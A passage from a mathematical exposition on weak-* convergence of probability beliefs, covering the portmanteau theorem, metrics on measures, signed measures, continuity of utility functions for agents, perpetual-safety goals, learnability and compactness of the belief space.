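This function equals 1 on F and falls to 0 at distance 1/k from it. It is continuous and at least as large as the indicator of F, so μ_n(F) ≤ E_n[h_k] for every n. Now hold k fixed and let n grow. The right-hand side tends to E_μ[h_k], which gives

lim sup μ_n(F) ≤ E_μ[h_k].

This holds for every k. As k grows, h_k decreases to the indicator of F, because any point outside a closed set lies at a positive distance from it. By countable additivity, E_μ[h_k] decreases to μ(F), which proves the condition. We have to take the limit in n before the limit in k, because for a fixed n the expectations E_n[h_k] decrease to μ_n(F), which gives no information about μ.

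The open-set condition follows by taking complements. For the third condition, let A° be the interior of A (A without its boundary points) and Ā its closure (A together with its boundary points). If the boundary has probability 0 under μ, then A°, A and Ā have the same probability under μ. Applying the open-set condition to A° and the closed-set condition to Ā then shows that μ_n(A) converges to μ(A).

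We still have to get from events back to functions. Any continuous f can be shifted and rescaled to take values in [0,1], and then

E_μ[f] = ∫₀¹ μ(f > t) dt.

By continuity, f equals t at every boundary point of the event f > t. The events f = t are disjoint for different t, so at most countably many of them have positive probability under μ. For every other t, the third condition gives μ_n(f > t) → μ(f > t). These probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their integrals over t also converge, and therefore E_n[f] → E_μ[f].

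The directions of the inequalities are easy to get wrong. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states the two conditions with "open" and "closed" exchanged. The point masses at 1/n are a quick check, since they show that a closed set can gain probability in the limit and an open set can lose it. The closed set {0} has probability 0 under each of them but probability 1 in the limit, and the open set of positive numbers has probability 1 under each of them but 0 in the limit.

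On [0,1], the third condition leads to a test that uses only intervals. *Weak and Weak\* Topologies* (Lyons, 2026) sets this test as an exercise for measures on the real line. The probability of the interval (a,b] has to converge whenever neither endpoint has positive probability under the limit. On binary sequences, prefix events have no boundary points, so all their probabilities converge. By contrast, every sequence is a boundary point of the event "infinitely many 1s appear", because changing its symbols from some late time onwards can make the event happen or fail. The boundary therefore has probability 1 under every belief, and the theorem gives no information about this event.

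### A distance between beliefs

A countable family of test functions also gives a metric. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, take a sequence u₁, u₂, … that is dense among the continuous functions with values between −1 and 1, and define

ρ(μ,ν) = Σ_j 2^(−j−1) |E_μ[u_j] − E_ν[u_j]|.

Each gap is at most 2, so the sum is at most 1. If every gap tends to 0, so does ρ, because for any J the first J terms tend to 0 and the rest add up to at most 2⁻ᴶ. Conversely, if ρ tends to 0, so does each gap, and the dense-family argument extends this convergence to every continuous function. The same estimates show that every ball around μ in this metric contains a basic neighbourhood of μ, and every basic neighbourhood of μ contains such a ball. The metric therefore gives the weak-* topology on Δ(X) as well as the same convergent sequences.

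The numerical value of ρ means little, because reordering the functions changes it. For binary sequences there is a more informative metric. Let v_k(μ,ν) be the total variation distance between the two beliefs about the first k symbols, which is half the sum of |μ(w) − ν(w)| over all strings w of length k, where μ(w) is the probability of the prefix w. *Effectively closed sets of measures and randomness* (2008) combines these distances into

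d(μ,ν) = Σ_k 2⁻ᵏ v_k(μ,ν), over k = 1, 2, 3, ….

Two beliefs that agree on all strings of length k are at most 2⁻ᵏ apart. Conversely, v_k ≤ 2ᵏ⁻¹·d, because every event about the first k symbols is also an event about the first k + 1, so v_k never decreases as k grows. For example, if d is 0.001, the two beliefs agree to within 0.016 on the probability of every event about the first five symbols.

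As k grows, v_k rises to the total variation distance on infinite sequences, because a single clopen event can approximate any given Borel event arbitrarily well under both beliefs. Weak-* convergence means that v_k tends to 0 along the sequence of beliefs for each fixed k, and convergence in total variation means that it does so uniformly in k. The fair coin and the coin that yields 1 with probability 0.501 are at total variation distance 1 on infinite sequences. But each toss adds at most 0.001 to v_k, so v_k is at most 0.001k and d is at most 0.002.

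The Wasserstein metric also gives the weak-* topology on a compact space. Like total variation distance, it is a supremum over infinitely many functions, but the limit on their steepness means that finitely many are enough to approximate it. Adding a constant to a function does not change the gap between its expectations under two beliefs, so we can require all the functions to vanish at one fixed point. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, every function in the class is then within ε of one of finitely many, so two beliefs that nearly agree on those few nearly agree on the whole class. *Completeness of the space of separable measures in the Kantorovich-Rubinshteĭn metric* shows that, among beliefs for which this metric is finite, it gives the topology of weak convergence exactly when the space has finite diameter.

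### Three sequences

Let μ_n be the uniform belief on the n points 1/n, 2/n, …, n/n. The expectation of a continuous function f is the average of its values at these points. This average is a Riemann sum for the integral of f over [0,1], so the beliefs converge to the uniform belief on [0,1]. For f(x) = x² the average is

(n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n²) = 1/3 + 1/(2n) + 1/(6n²),

which is 0.385 for n = 10 and 0.338 for n = 100, against a limit of 1/3. The Wasserstein distance to the limit is 1/(2n). The rational numbers, however, have probability 1 under every μ_n and probability 0 under the limit, so the total variation distance is always 1. This doesn't contradict the portmanteau theorem, because every point of [0,1] is a boundary point of the set of rationals. The example is less artificial than it may look. Every number that an ordinary computer's generator of uniform random numbers returns is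 rational, so by the standard of total variation its output is as far from uniform as possible.

For the second sequence, let μ_n describe fair coin flips for the first n tosses and 1s forever after. This is the earlier example of coin flips followed by 0s with the two symbols exchanged, so these beliefs also converge to the fair-coin measure while staying at total variation distance 1 from it. The discounted reward has expectation

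½(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) + 2⁻ⁿ = ½ + 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹

under μ_n and ½ under the fair coin. For n = 20 the difference is less than one part in two million.

The distances v_k are 0 up to k = n. After that, v_k = 1 − 2^(n−k), which is ½ at k = n + 1 and more than 0.999 at k = n + 10. An agent still observing after toss n will therefore notice the change almost at once. In the metric d, the two beliefs are only (2/3)·2⁻ⁿ apart, because d gives small weights to the terms where they differ.

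Finally, suppose the beliefs alternate between the fair coin and Laplace's rule. The probability of the prefix 11 then alternates between 1/4 and 1/3, so the sequence does not converge. Checking only the discounted reward would not reveal this, because its expectation is ½ under both beliefs. No sequence that keeps alternating between two different beliefs converges, since by the uniqueness part of the Riesz–Markov theorem some continuous function has different expectations under them. The odd-numbered terms still form a convergent subsequence. Every sequence of beliefs on a compact space has one, because Δ(X) is compact. The running averages of the alternating beliefs also converge, to the equal mixture of the two, which gives the prefix 11 probability 7/24.

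### Choosing between weak-* and total variation

Alexander Appel defended the weak topology for hypotheses about an agent's environment in a 2020 exposition of the basic theory of inframeasures. He mainly argues that convergence in total variation is too strict for agents whose hypotheses do not include the truth, because it requires a perfect match among the hypotheses. Weak-* convergence only requires hypotheses that stay accurate for longer and longer. He compares this to time discounting, under which events in the distant future matter little. He also values the topology for its duality and compactness properties.

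Coin tosses support this view. Suppose an agent considers only coins with rational biases and the true bias is 1/√2. Every hypothesis is at total variation distance 1 from the truth, however close its bias is to 1/√2, just as a coin with bias 0.501 is from a fair one. But the probability of any fixed string is a polynomial in the bias, so as the rational biases approach 1/√2, the corresponding beliefs converge to the truth in the weak-* topology. For independent tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, closeness in total variation requires a perfect match. This isn't true in general, since a mixture that gives the truth weight 0.99 lies within total variation distance 0.01 of it.

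The second of the three sequences shows a drawback of this tolerance. After n tosses, μ_n predicts a 1 with certainty, while the fair coin gives it probability ½, so the closeness of the two beliefs at the start doesn't help an agent that acts at time n + 1. Weak-* convergence does carry over to predictions after a fixed string w if w has positive probability under the limit, because the prediction is then the ratio μ_n(w1)/μ_n(w), whose numerator and denominator both converge. If w has probability 0 under the limit, the predictions after w need not converge.

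Total variation is the better choice when every event matters. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, study learners that receive only partial feedback about the losses from their actions. Among their tools is a standard inequality for any random variable Y with values between a and b:

E_μ[Y] − E_ν[Y] ≤ (b − a)·d_TV(μ,ν) ≤ (b − a)·√(½D(μ‖ν)).

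Here D(μ‖ν) is the relative entropy, the expectation under μ of the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. The random variable does not have to be continuous, so one number controls the error in every bounded quantity. Relative entropy is also easy to compute for independent observations, because it adds across them. For one toss, the relative entropy between the fair coin and the 0.501 coin is about 0.000002, so the inequality bounds the total variation distance over k tosses by about 0.001·√k. The bound is 0.01 for a hundred tosses and 0.1 for ten thousand. It reaches 1 and becomes useless at about a million tosses.

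Much of the conflict between the two notions therefore disappears when the horizon is fixed. Someone who cares only about the first thousand observations can measure total variation distance on those alone, and weak-* convergence guarantees that this distance tends to 0. The conflict remains for events with no deadline. Suppose a 1 records the failure of a machine, and under μ_n the machine is certain to fail at time n and at no other time. These beliefs converge weak-* to the belief that the machine never fails, although each gives probability 1 to its failing at some time. The event "a failure occurs" is open, so the portmanteau theorem gives a lower bound on its probability late in the sequence. A safety argument would need an upper bound, which convergence in total variation would provide.

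Setwise convergence is stronger than weak convergence but weaker than convergence in total variation. It requires μ_n(A) → μ(A) for every Borel set A but lets the rate depend on A. *Sequential convergence on the space of Borel measures* (2021) prefers it for certain purposes, because some results about limits of measures, such as the Vitali–Hahn–Saks theorem, hold for setwise convergence and can fail for weak convergence. Beliefs on [0,1] with density 1 + sin(2πnx) converge setwise to the uniform belief, since the probability of each interval differs from its length by at most 1/(πn), and finite unions of intervals approximate every Borel set. Yet the total variation distance stays at 1/π (about 0.32), because for every n the probability of the set where the sine is positive exceeds its length by that amount. This is consistent with setwise convergence because the set changes with n.

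| Sequence of beliefs | Weak-* | Setwise | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point masses at 1/n | Converges | Does not converge | Does not converge |
| Uniform on {1/n, …, n/n} | Converges | Does not converge | Does not converge |
| Density 1 + sin(2πnx) on [0,1] | Converges | Converges | Does not converge |
| (1 − 1/n)μ + (1/n)ν, for fixed beliefs μ and ν | Converges | Converges | Converges |

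### What "weak" means

Probabilists say "weak convergence" for what functional analysts call weak-* convergence, and functional analysts use "weak convergence" for a stronger condition. If B is a Banach space (a complete normed vector space, such as C(X) with the sup norm), its dual B′ is the space of continuous linear functionals on B. A sequence ℓₙ in B′ converges to ℓ in the weak-* topology if ℓₙ(f) → ℓ(f) for every f in B. It converges in the weak topology if φ(ℓₙ) → φ(ℓ) for every continuous linear functional φ on B′, and there are usually many more of these than elements of B.

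The finite signed measures on X make up the dual of C(X), and a sequence of them converges to μ in the weak-* topology when the integral of every continuous function converges to its integral under μ. Weak convergence requires convergence under every norm-continuous linear functional on the measures, including the one that sends a measure to its value on a fixed Borel set. *The Josefson–Nissenzweig theorem, Grothendieck property, and finitely supported measures on compact spaces* (2020) uses both notions and defines weak convergence of a sequence as convergence on every Borel set, which is setwise convergence. The point masses at 1/n converge to the point mass at 0 in the weak-* topology but not setwise, because each gives {0} measure 0 and the limit gives it measure 1.

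The notation σ(B′,B) avoids the ambiguity by naming the space of functionals first and the space of test elements second. *The weak-∗ topology on the dual of a Banach space*, from Teoremi ed esercizi di Analisi, defines the weak-* topology as σ(B′,B) but calls it "the weak topology" in the same sentence. When a theorem about "weak" convergence of measures comes from an unfamiliar source, it is safest to check which functions or sets the definition uses.

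### Signed measures

Several of these facts about beliefs fail for signed measures, which infra-Bayesianism uses. The most common error is to treat the weak-* topology as metrizable on the whole space of finite signed measures. Lyons's handout, for example, states that if a space has a countable dense subset, the weak-* topology on its whole dual is metrizable. This is true on bounded subsets of the dual, such as the unit ball, and the handout's later compactness argument concerns only the unit ball. Teoremi ed esercizi di Analisi restricts the claim to the unit ball.

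Staněk (2024), in *Vague and basic convergence of signed measures*, gives a short proof that no metric describes convergence for all finite signed measures on the real line, and the argument also applies to [0,1]. Write δ_x for the point mass at x, and suppose some metric has the same convergent sequences as the weak-* topology. For each fixed m, the signed measures m(δ₀ − δ_{1/n}) converge to 0 as n grows, because f(1/n) approaches f(0) for every continuous function f. So for each m we can choose an n_m for which m(δ₀ − δ_{1/n_m}) is within 1/m of 0 in the metric. These measures converge to 0 in the metric as m grows. But their total masses, counting positive and negative parts together, are 2m, which is unbounded, and a weak-* convergent sequence must have bounded total mass, so no such metric exists.

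We can also see the failure directly. Choose the n_m to be increasing, and let f be a continuous function with f(0) = 0 and f(1/n_m) = 1/√m for every m. The integral of f against the mth signed measure is then −√m, which does not tend to 0.

Staněk's proof shows that no metric on all the signed measures has the same convergent sequences as the weak-* topology. This is stronger than showing that no metric gives the topology itself, because two different topologies can have the same convergent sequences. The formula for ρ still defines a metric on all the signed measures, but some sequences converge in it without converging in the weak-* sense. The dense-family argument fails here because the factor 2 in its inequality becomes a sum of masses that may grow without bound.

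The test with intervals also fails for signed measures. Staněk describes a sequence of signed measures of the form δ_a − δ_b, each the difference of two point masses, in which the interval [a,b) repeatedly sweeps across [0,1) while its length shrinks to 0. The sequence converges to 0 in the weak-* sense, but for every x in [0,1), the measure of [0,x] equals 0 infinitely often and 1 infinitely often.

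Appel's exposition first used a Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric on signed measures, but he later withdrew that definition and noted that weak convergence was the right concept. The change makes no difference for beliefs on a compact space, because there the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric is the Wasserstein metric and gives the weak-* topology. *Kantorovich type topologies on spaces of measures and convergence of barycenters* (2022) notes that the Kantorovich–Rubinstein and weak-* topologies also agree on all nonnegative measures, but that on the space of all signed measures neither contains the other except in trivial cases.

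For signed measures on [0,1], convergence in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein norm does not imply weak-* convergence. The measures √n(δ₀ − δ_{1/n}) converge to 0 in this norm, because a function of slope at most 1 changes by at most 1/n between 0 and 1/n, which makes their norm at most 1/√n. But they do not converge to 0 in the weak-* topology, because the continuous function √x has integral −1 against each of them. In the other direction, no ball in this norm contains a weak-* neighbourhood of 0. For any finite list of continuous functions on [0,1], there is a nonzero signed measure against which all of them integrate to 0. Every multiple of that measure lies in the basic neighbourhood of 0 defined by the list, however large its norm.

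## Choosing utilities that respect convergence of beliefs

An expected-utility agent has a belief μ about the outcome and a utility function u that assigns each outcome a number, and it ranks its options by E_μ[u]. Its belief is usually only approximately right, since it may have truncated a table of probabilities or estimated a coin's bias from finitely many flips. It therefore needs small errors in the belief to cause only small errors in expected utility. If we measure errors in the belief by the weak-* topology, E_{μ_n}[u] must converge to E_μ[u] whenever the beliefs μ_n converge to μ.

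Expected utility is weak-*-continuous for every utility u in C(X), by the definition of weak-* convergence, and for no other utility. To see why u must be continuous, suppose x_n converges to x in X. The point masses δ_{x_n} then converge to δ_x, because f(x_n) → f(x) for every continuous f. The expected utility of a point mass at y is u(y). So if expected utility is weak-*-continuous, u(x_n) must converge to u(x), and u is therefore continuous.

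### Which functionals are weak-*-continuous

In this argument, we assumed that the agent's values are expectations of some utility function. We can drop that assumption and start from a linear functional L on the finite signed measures on X. Write m(f) for the integral of f against a measure m. Then L is weak-*-continuous exactly when there is an f in C(X) with L(m) = m(f) for every m. Any L of this form is continuous by the definition of the topology. *Topological vector spaces* (Hanche-Olsen, 2004) gives a short proof of the converse that works for the dual of any normed space.

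Since L is continuous at 0, there are finitely many continuous functions f₁, …, f_k and a δ > 0 such that |L(m)| < 1 whenever |m(f_j)| < δ for every j. Suppose that m(f_j) = 0 for every j. The same is then true of every multiple tm, so |t|·|L(m)| < 1 for every t, which is possible only if L(m) = 0. It follows that two measures with the same integrals of f₁, …, f_k have the same value under L, because L is 0 on their difference. So L(m) is a linear function of the k numbers m(f₁), …, m(f_k), and

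L(m) = c₁m(f₁) + … + c_k m(f_k) = m(c₁f₁ + … + c_k f_k).

The function we wanted is f = c₁f₁ + … + c_k f_k. The lecture notes *Advanced Analysis, Notes 11* prove the last step by induction on k and state the result for any family of test functionals. In the topology generated by the family, the continuous linear functionals are exactly the linear combinations of its members.

On [0,1], the functional that sends a measure m to m({0}) is continuous in total variation but not weak-*-continuous. Weak-* continuity would require a continuous function f with m({0}) = ∫ f dm for every m, but f would have to be the indicator of {0}, which is discontinuous.

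An agent has no need to value signed measures, so it is useful to have a version for beliefs alone. Suppose U assigns a value to every belief in Δ(X), is weak-*-continuous, and respects mixtures, so that

U((1 − t)μ + tν) = (1 − t)U(μ) + tU(ν).

Let u(x) = U(δ_x), which is continuous by the argument with point masses. If μ has finitely many possible outcomes, it is a mixture of point masses, so U(μ) = E_μ[u]. Any other belief is a limit of such beliefs, which we get by cutting X into finitely many smaller and smaller pieces and moving the probability of each piece to one of its points. Both sides of the equation are weak-*-continuous in μ, so the equation holds for every belief.

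A weak-*-continuous utility must also respect mixtures to be an expectation. For example, the variance of a belief on [0,1] is weak-*-continuous, but it is not the expectation of any function, since it is 0 for every point mass and positive for every other belief.

Restricting utilities to C(X) loses no information about a belief, because the uniqueness part of the Riesz–Markov theorem implies that any two different beliefs give different expectations to some continuous function. A single utility may not distinguish them. For example, the discounted reward has the same expectation under Laplace's rule and the fair coin, but its square has different expectations. The restriction excludes only utilities whose expected value can jump as beliefs converge.

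### Checking a utility on binary sequences

Let τ_n(u) be the supremum of |u(x) − u(y)| over all pairs of binary sequences x and y that agree through time n. This measures how much the utility u can depend on what happens after time n, and u is continuous exactly when τ_n(u) → 0.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) requires that for every ε there is a horizon after which nothing changes the value by more than ε. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) requires that for each sequence x, the infimum and supremum of u over all continuations of the first n symbols of x converge to u(x) as n grows. For bounded utilities the two conditions are equivalent by Dini's theorem. The gap between the supremum and the infimum is a continuous function of x, because it depends only on the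 first n symbols, and it decreases as n grows, so if it tends to 0 at every x, it does so uniformly.

The numbers τ_n also tell us how accurate a belief has to be. Let v_n(μ,ν) again be the total variation distance between two beliefs about the first n symbols. Then

|E_μ[u] − E_ν[u]| ≤ τ_n(u) + (max u − min u)·v_n(μ,ν).

To prove this, we can replace u(x) by the midpoint between the infimum and the supremum of u over all sequences that share x's first n symbols. This changes each of the two expectations by at most τ_n(u)/2, and the new function depends only on the first n symbols. For the discounted reward, τ_n is 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose we compare a fair coin with one that yields 1 with probability 0.501, and take n = 10. Then τ_n is about 0.00098 and v_n about 0.00246, so the bound is about 0.0034. The actual difference in expected reward is 0.001.

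Other discounted sums pass the check too. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward at step t has weight γᵗ, with t starting at 0, the rewards from step H onwards can change the total by at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, this is below 0.01 when H is at least 917. The reward at a step may also depend on the history. Yang and colleagues apply the same estimate to reward machines, which are finite automata that change state in response to events and give a reward at each transition.

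Wyeth and Hutter need the check for AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable environments by their simplicity. They allow any continuous utility function of the whole history in place of AIXI's sum of rewards. Some of AIXI's hypotheses describe only a finite stretch of history, and one can read this as a chance that the agent dies. Finite histories then need utilities too, and continuity requires the utilities of longer and longer prefixes of an infinite history to converge to the utility of that history.

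### Goals about the infinite future

Now let u(x) = 1 if x consists of 1s forever and u(x) = 0 otherwise. The point mass on n 1s followed by 0s forever has expected utility 0 for every n, but as n grows these point masses converge to the point mass on 111…, which has expected utility 1. The same example rules out using the long-run average as the utility, meaning the limit of (x₁ + … + x_m)/m as m grows, or the lower limit if the limit does not exist. The long-run average is 0 for any finite number of 1s followed by 0s forever, but 1 for 111….

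The first goal is discontinuous only at the sequence 111…, so by the portmanteau theorem its expected value still converges if the limiting belief gives that sequence probability 0. The long-run average is discontinuous everywhere, since changing the symbols after any finite time can move it to 0 or to 1.

Many safety goals resemble "all 1s forever". If a 1 records a failure, for example, safety means the sequence 000…. More generally, "nothing bad ever happens" is a closed event, because if something bad happens, it does so by some finite time, and this rules the event out. By the portmanteau inequality for closed sets, the event's probability can therefore jump up in the limit but not down.

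A small constant risk produces the same jump as the earlier machine that is certain to fail at time n. Suppose a component fails at each step with probability p, independently of the past. For every positive p, it is certain to fail eventually. But as p shrinks to 0, the beliefs converge to certainty that it never fails, so the limit can be safe even when none of the beliefs approaching it are.

In the other direction, the inequality implies that if infinitely many of the approximations are safe with probability at least 0.99, so is the limit. It also implies that if the limit fails with probability 0.1, the approximations fail with probability at least 0.1 minus an error that tends to 0.

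To transfer safety from the limit to its approximations, we need a bound on late failures that holds for all of them at once. Suppose that under every μ_k the probability of a first failure after time n is at most c_n, with c_n → 0. Then

μ_k(never fails) ≥ μ_k(no failure through time n) − c_n.

For fixed n, the first term on the right converges to its value under the limit, which is at least the limit's probability of never failing. Letting k and then n go to infinity shows that the probability of never failing converges. A risk of at most 0.001·2⁻ᵗ at each step t gives such a bound, with c_n = 0.001·2⁻ⁿ, but a constant risk per step does not, however small it is.

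### Repairing a discontinuous goal

The simplest fix is to use a finite horizon. The utility that is 1 if no failure occurs in the first N steps, and 0 otherwise, is continuous because τ_n is 0 from n = N onwards. However, nothing after step N affects this utility, not even a failure that is certain to occur at step N + 1.

Discounting avoids the sharp cut-off. We can give a first failure at time T the value 1 − γᵀ and never failing the value 1. For γ = 0.99, a component with a one-in-a-million risk of failure at each step then has an expected utility of about 0.9999, although it is certain to fail eventually. But late failures count for very little. A certain failure at step 1000 is only as bad as a 1 in 23,000 chance of failure at step 1.

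Reinforcement-learning researchers have applied similar repairs to goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements with words such as "always" and "eventually". Yang and colleagues describe several methods that replace such a goal with an objective that has extra parameters, such as discount factors. The goal and the objective have the same optimal policies only in a limit that the parameters never reach.

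A third option is to make the event fuzzy by replacing its indicator with a continuous function between 0 and 1. If the goal is for a battery's charge to be at least 0.2, the utility can rise from 0 at a charge of 0.19 to 1 at 0.2. The expected utility then overstates the probability of success by at most the probability of a charge between 0.19 and 0.2. If the ramp runs from 0.2 to 0.21 instead, the expected utility understates the probability of success. The width of the ramp is arbitrary. Later we will use such functions to update on events whose indicators are discontinuous.

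For perpetual safety, only the overstating kind is useful. A continuous function that is nowhere above the indicator of {000…} is at most 0 at every sequence with a failure. Such sequences come arbitrarily close to 000…, so by continuity the function is at most 0 at 000… too. Its expectation therefore never gives a positive lower bound on the probability of perpetual safety.

One can also keep the original goal and settle for a one-sided guarantee. A utility is upper semicontinuous if lim sup u(x_n) ≤ u(x) whenever x_n → x, and lower semicontinuous if lim inf u(x_n) ≥ u(x). Wyeth and Hutter's condition combines the two, with the supremum over continuations testing the first and the infimum testing the second. If u is bounded and upper semicontinuous, the suprema over continuations are continuous functions that decrease to u, and the proof of the closed-set inequality gives

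lim sup E_n[u] ≤ E_μ[u].

For bounded lower semicontinuous utilities, lim inf E_n[u] ≥ E_μ[u].

| Utility of a binary sequence | τ_n | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | 2⁻ⁿ | Continuous |
| 1 if no 1 appears in the first N steps, otherwise 0 | 0 for n ≥ N | Continuous |
| 1 if every symbol is 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | Upper semicontinuous |
| 1 if a 1 ever appears, otherwise 0 | 1 | Lower semicontinuous |
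| 1 − 1/t if the first 1 appears at time t, 0 if none does | 1 | Lower semicontinuous |
| Long-run average | 1 | Neither |

The utility with value 1 − 1/t is Wyeth and Hutter's example of a goal with no optimal policy. If the agent chooses the symbols itself, it always does better by waiting one more step before choosing a 1, but waiting forever is worth 0. Upper semicontinuity rules out this failure on a compact space, but it does not ensure that approximations to a good limit are good, as the component with a small constant risk shows.

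Finally, we can keep the utility u and change the topology by adding u to the test functions. By the general form of the theorem on continuous functionals, the continuous linear functionals are then exactly the integrals of functions f + cu, with f in C(X) and c a number. But if u is discontinuous, Δ(X) is no longer compact. In that case, there are points x_n → x for which u(x_n) stays at least some ε > 0 away from u(x). Any convergent subsequence of the point masses δ_{x_n} would still have to converge to δ_x, but their expected utilities u(x_n) do not converge to u(x) along any subsequence. So no subsequence converges in the new topology, and the standard argument for the existence of optimal policies no longer applies.

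### Whether continuity is only a convenience

All these repairs change the goal or weaken the guarantees, so one may object that requiring continuity makes the mathematics easier but doesn't help the agent. People do seem to hold goals that this requirement excludes. Someone may want humanity never to die out, or want never to break a promise, without caring less about later centuries.

Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper (2011), in *A von Neumann–Morgenstern Representation Result without Weak Continuity Assumption*, make a related objection to weak continuity as an axiom about preferences. They call it "primarily a technical" condition and question whether it is normative. By contrast, they see some normative appeal in the Archimedean axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected-utility theory, which concerns only mixtures of two alternatives. Under this axiom, if μ is better than ν and ν is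 better than η, then some mixtures of μ and η are better than ν and some are worse.

Economists often call both conditions "continuity". Uyanik and Khan (2021) point out in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* that the word has many meanings, some of which become equivalent only under extra mathematical structure. The other main axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is independence, which means that if μ is better than ν, it stays better when we mix both with the same third belief in the same proportion. Given independence, the two continuity conditions are equivalent on a finite space, where every utility is continuous, but not always on an infinite space. An agent that maximises the probability of 1s forever satisfies independence and the Archimedean axiom, since it maximises an expected utility.

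Closedness rules out such an agent. Suppose μ_n → μ and ν_n → ν in the weak-* topology, and the agent finds μ_n at least as good as ν_n for every n. Closedness requires the agent to find μ at least as good as ν. Grandmont showed how this condition yields a continuous utility in *Continuity properties of a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility* (1972). Hosoya states the result for separable metric spaces, which include all compact metric spaces, in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (2023). On such a space, a complete and transitive preference over beliefs has a bounded continuous utility exactly when it satisfies independence and closedness.

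In Hosoya's account, Grandmont's proof first uses closedness to obtain a weak-*-continuous function that represents the preference. It then uses independence to choose a representation that extends to a continuous linear functional on measures, and the duality theorem to turn this functional into a continuous utility. Hosoya's own proof is more elementary. It takes the utility that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives for beliefs with finitely many outcomes and shows that any jump in it would contradict closedness.

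For example, suppose the agent's goal is 1s forever. Let P give the sequences 111… and 000… probability ½ each, so its expected utility is ½. For every n, the agent prefers P to a guarantee of n 1s followed by 0s. If its preferences were closed, it would also find P at least as good as the limit of these guarantees, which is a guarantee of 1s forever, but it prefers that guarantee to P.

This shows what an agent with a continuous utility is committed to, but not that the other agent is irrational. Someone who cares only about 1s lasting forever has no reason to value a trillion of them, and could accept the preferences in the example. Closedness also depends on treating a trillion 1s followed by 0s as close to 1s forever, which follows from our choice of a distance based on early agreement. The axiomatic defence is therefore convincing for agents who already regard such outcomes as nearly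 equivalent, but for anyone else it restates the disagreement as one about preferences.

Delbaen and colleagues show that closedness is unnecessary in some settings. For probability distributions over amounts of money in an interval, they assume independence, the Archimedean axiom, and a preference for distributions that make larger amounts more likely. These conditions give a bounded nondecreasing utility that may have jumps. In one of their examples, utility is 0 for amounts below 0, 1 for amounts from 0 to 1, and 2 for amounts above 1. A fair gamble between an amount with utility 0 and an amount with utility 1 has expected utility ½, which no sure amount has.

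If the distributions have compact support and the agent is also risk-averse, the utility is concave, and they conclude that it is continuous. They state this for every interval, but continuity can fail at an interval's lowest point. For example, the utility on [0,1] that is 0 at 0 and 1 everywhere else is nondecreasing and concave but jumps at 0.

When the space is not compact, closedness forces the utility to be bounded, which is too strong a requirement even for ordinary economics. Hosoya notes that closedness excludes the logarithm and the square root as utilities for wealth, and he replaces it with a weaker condition. On a compact space, every continuous function is bounded anyway.

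A better argument for continuity applies if the agent has to evaluate its goal by computation. Suppose a program reads a record one symbol at a time and can return u(x) to any accuracy we request. It stops after finitely many symbols, so it gives the same answer for every record that begins with them. The utilities of all these records therefore lie within twice the requested accuracy of each other, so u is continuous. Yang and colleagues use a stronger classical result, that the required horizon is then computable too. No program can evaluate the goal of 1s forever in this way, because it can never stop and confirm success.

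Learning gives a similar reason to choose continuous objectives. An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang and colleagues prove that every continuous objective is PAC-learnable. They choose a horizon after which later steps can change the objective by at most a fixed fraction of ε, and replace those steps with an arbitrary repeated one. An existing algorithm then solves the resulting finite-horizon problem. They set the fraction to half, but the replacement can introduce that much error twice, once for the chosen policy and once for the best one. The fraction should therefore be a third, and the theorem still holds with this correction. The states of the finite problem are whole histories,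 so their number grows exponentially with the horizon, and the guarantee may be useless in practice.

The goal of never failing is not learnable in this sense. Suppose one of two actions is perfectly safe, the other fails with probability p at each use, and the agent doesn't know which is which. For any fixed number of samples, we can make p so small that the agent will almost certainly see no failures. It then has to choose the same policy whichever action is safe. Any policy uses at least one of the actions infinitely often, and if that is the risky one, failure is certain. So in one of the two cases the policy's chance of never failing is at most ½, although always using the safe action would succeed with certainty. With a discounted goal, the agent could ignore the difference between the actions once p was small enough.

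These arguments concern what an agent can compute or learn, and a person may still want something that no finite record can confirm. Yang and colleagues also note that continuity is sufficient but not necessary for learnability. But to pursue perpetual safety, an agent needs more information than weak-* closeness provides, such as a proof that one action is perfectly safe or a bound on late failures that holds for every belief the agent considers possible.

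## Proving that a best policy exists

Every continuous function on a compact space attains a maximum, so an agent with a continuous utility has a best option whenever its options form a compact set. Without compactness, a continuous function may have no maximum. On the open interval (0, 1), f(x) = x gets as close to 1 as we like but never reaches it. The weak-* topology is useful here because it makes expected utility continuous and still leaves the set of beliefs compact.

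### Why the set of beliefs is compact

The Banach–Alaoglu theorem states that the closed unit ball in the dual of any normed space is weak-* compact. In the dual of C(X), this ball consists of the signed measures with total variation at most 1. Beliefs are the measures in the ball for which every nonnegative continuous function has a nonnegative integral and the constant function 1 has integral 1. Weak-* limits preserve both properties, so Δ(X) is a closed subset of a compact set and therefore compact. Since the topology of Δ(X) is metrizable, every sequence of beliefs has a subsequence that converges to a belief.

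On binary sequences we can prove this directly. Let μ₁, μ₂, … be beliefs, and let w₁, w₂, … be a list of the finite strings. The probabilities μ_n(w₁) lie in [0,1], so they converge along some subsequence. Within that subsequence we can find a further one along which the probabilities of w₂ also converge, and so on for every string. To get a single subsequence that works for all the strings, we take one belief from the first subsequence, a later one from the second, a still later one from the third, and so on. From its jth term onwards, this diagonal sequence lies in the jth subsequence, so the probability of every string w converges along it to a limit p(w).

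Each equation μ_n(w) = μ_n(w0) + μ_n(w1) involves only three numbers, so it also holds for the limits. The limits are nonnegative, and the empty string still has probability 1. The table p is therefore consistent and comes from exactly one belief. By the prefix test, the diagonal sequence converges to that belief.

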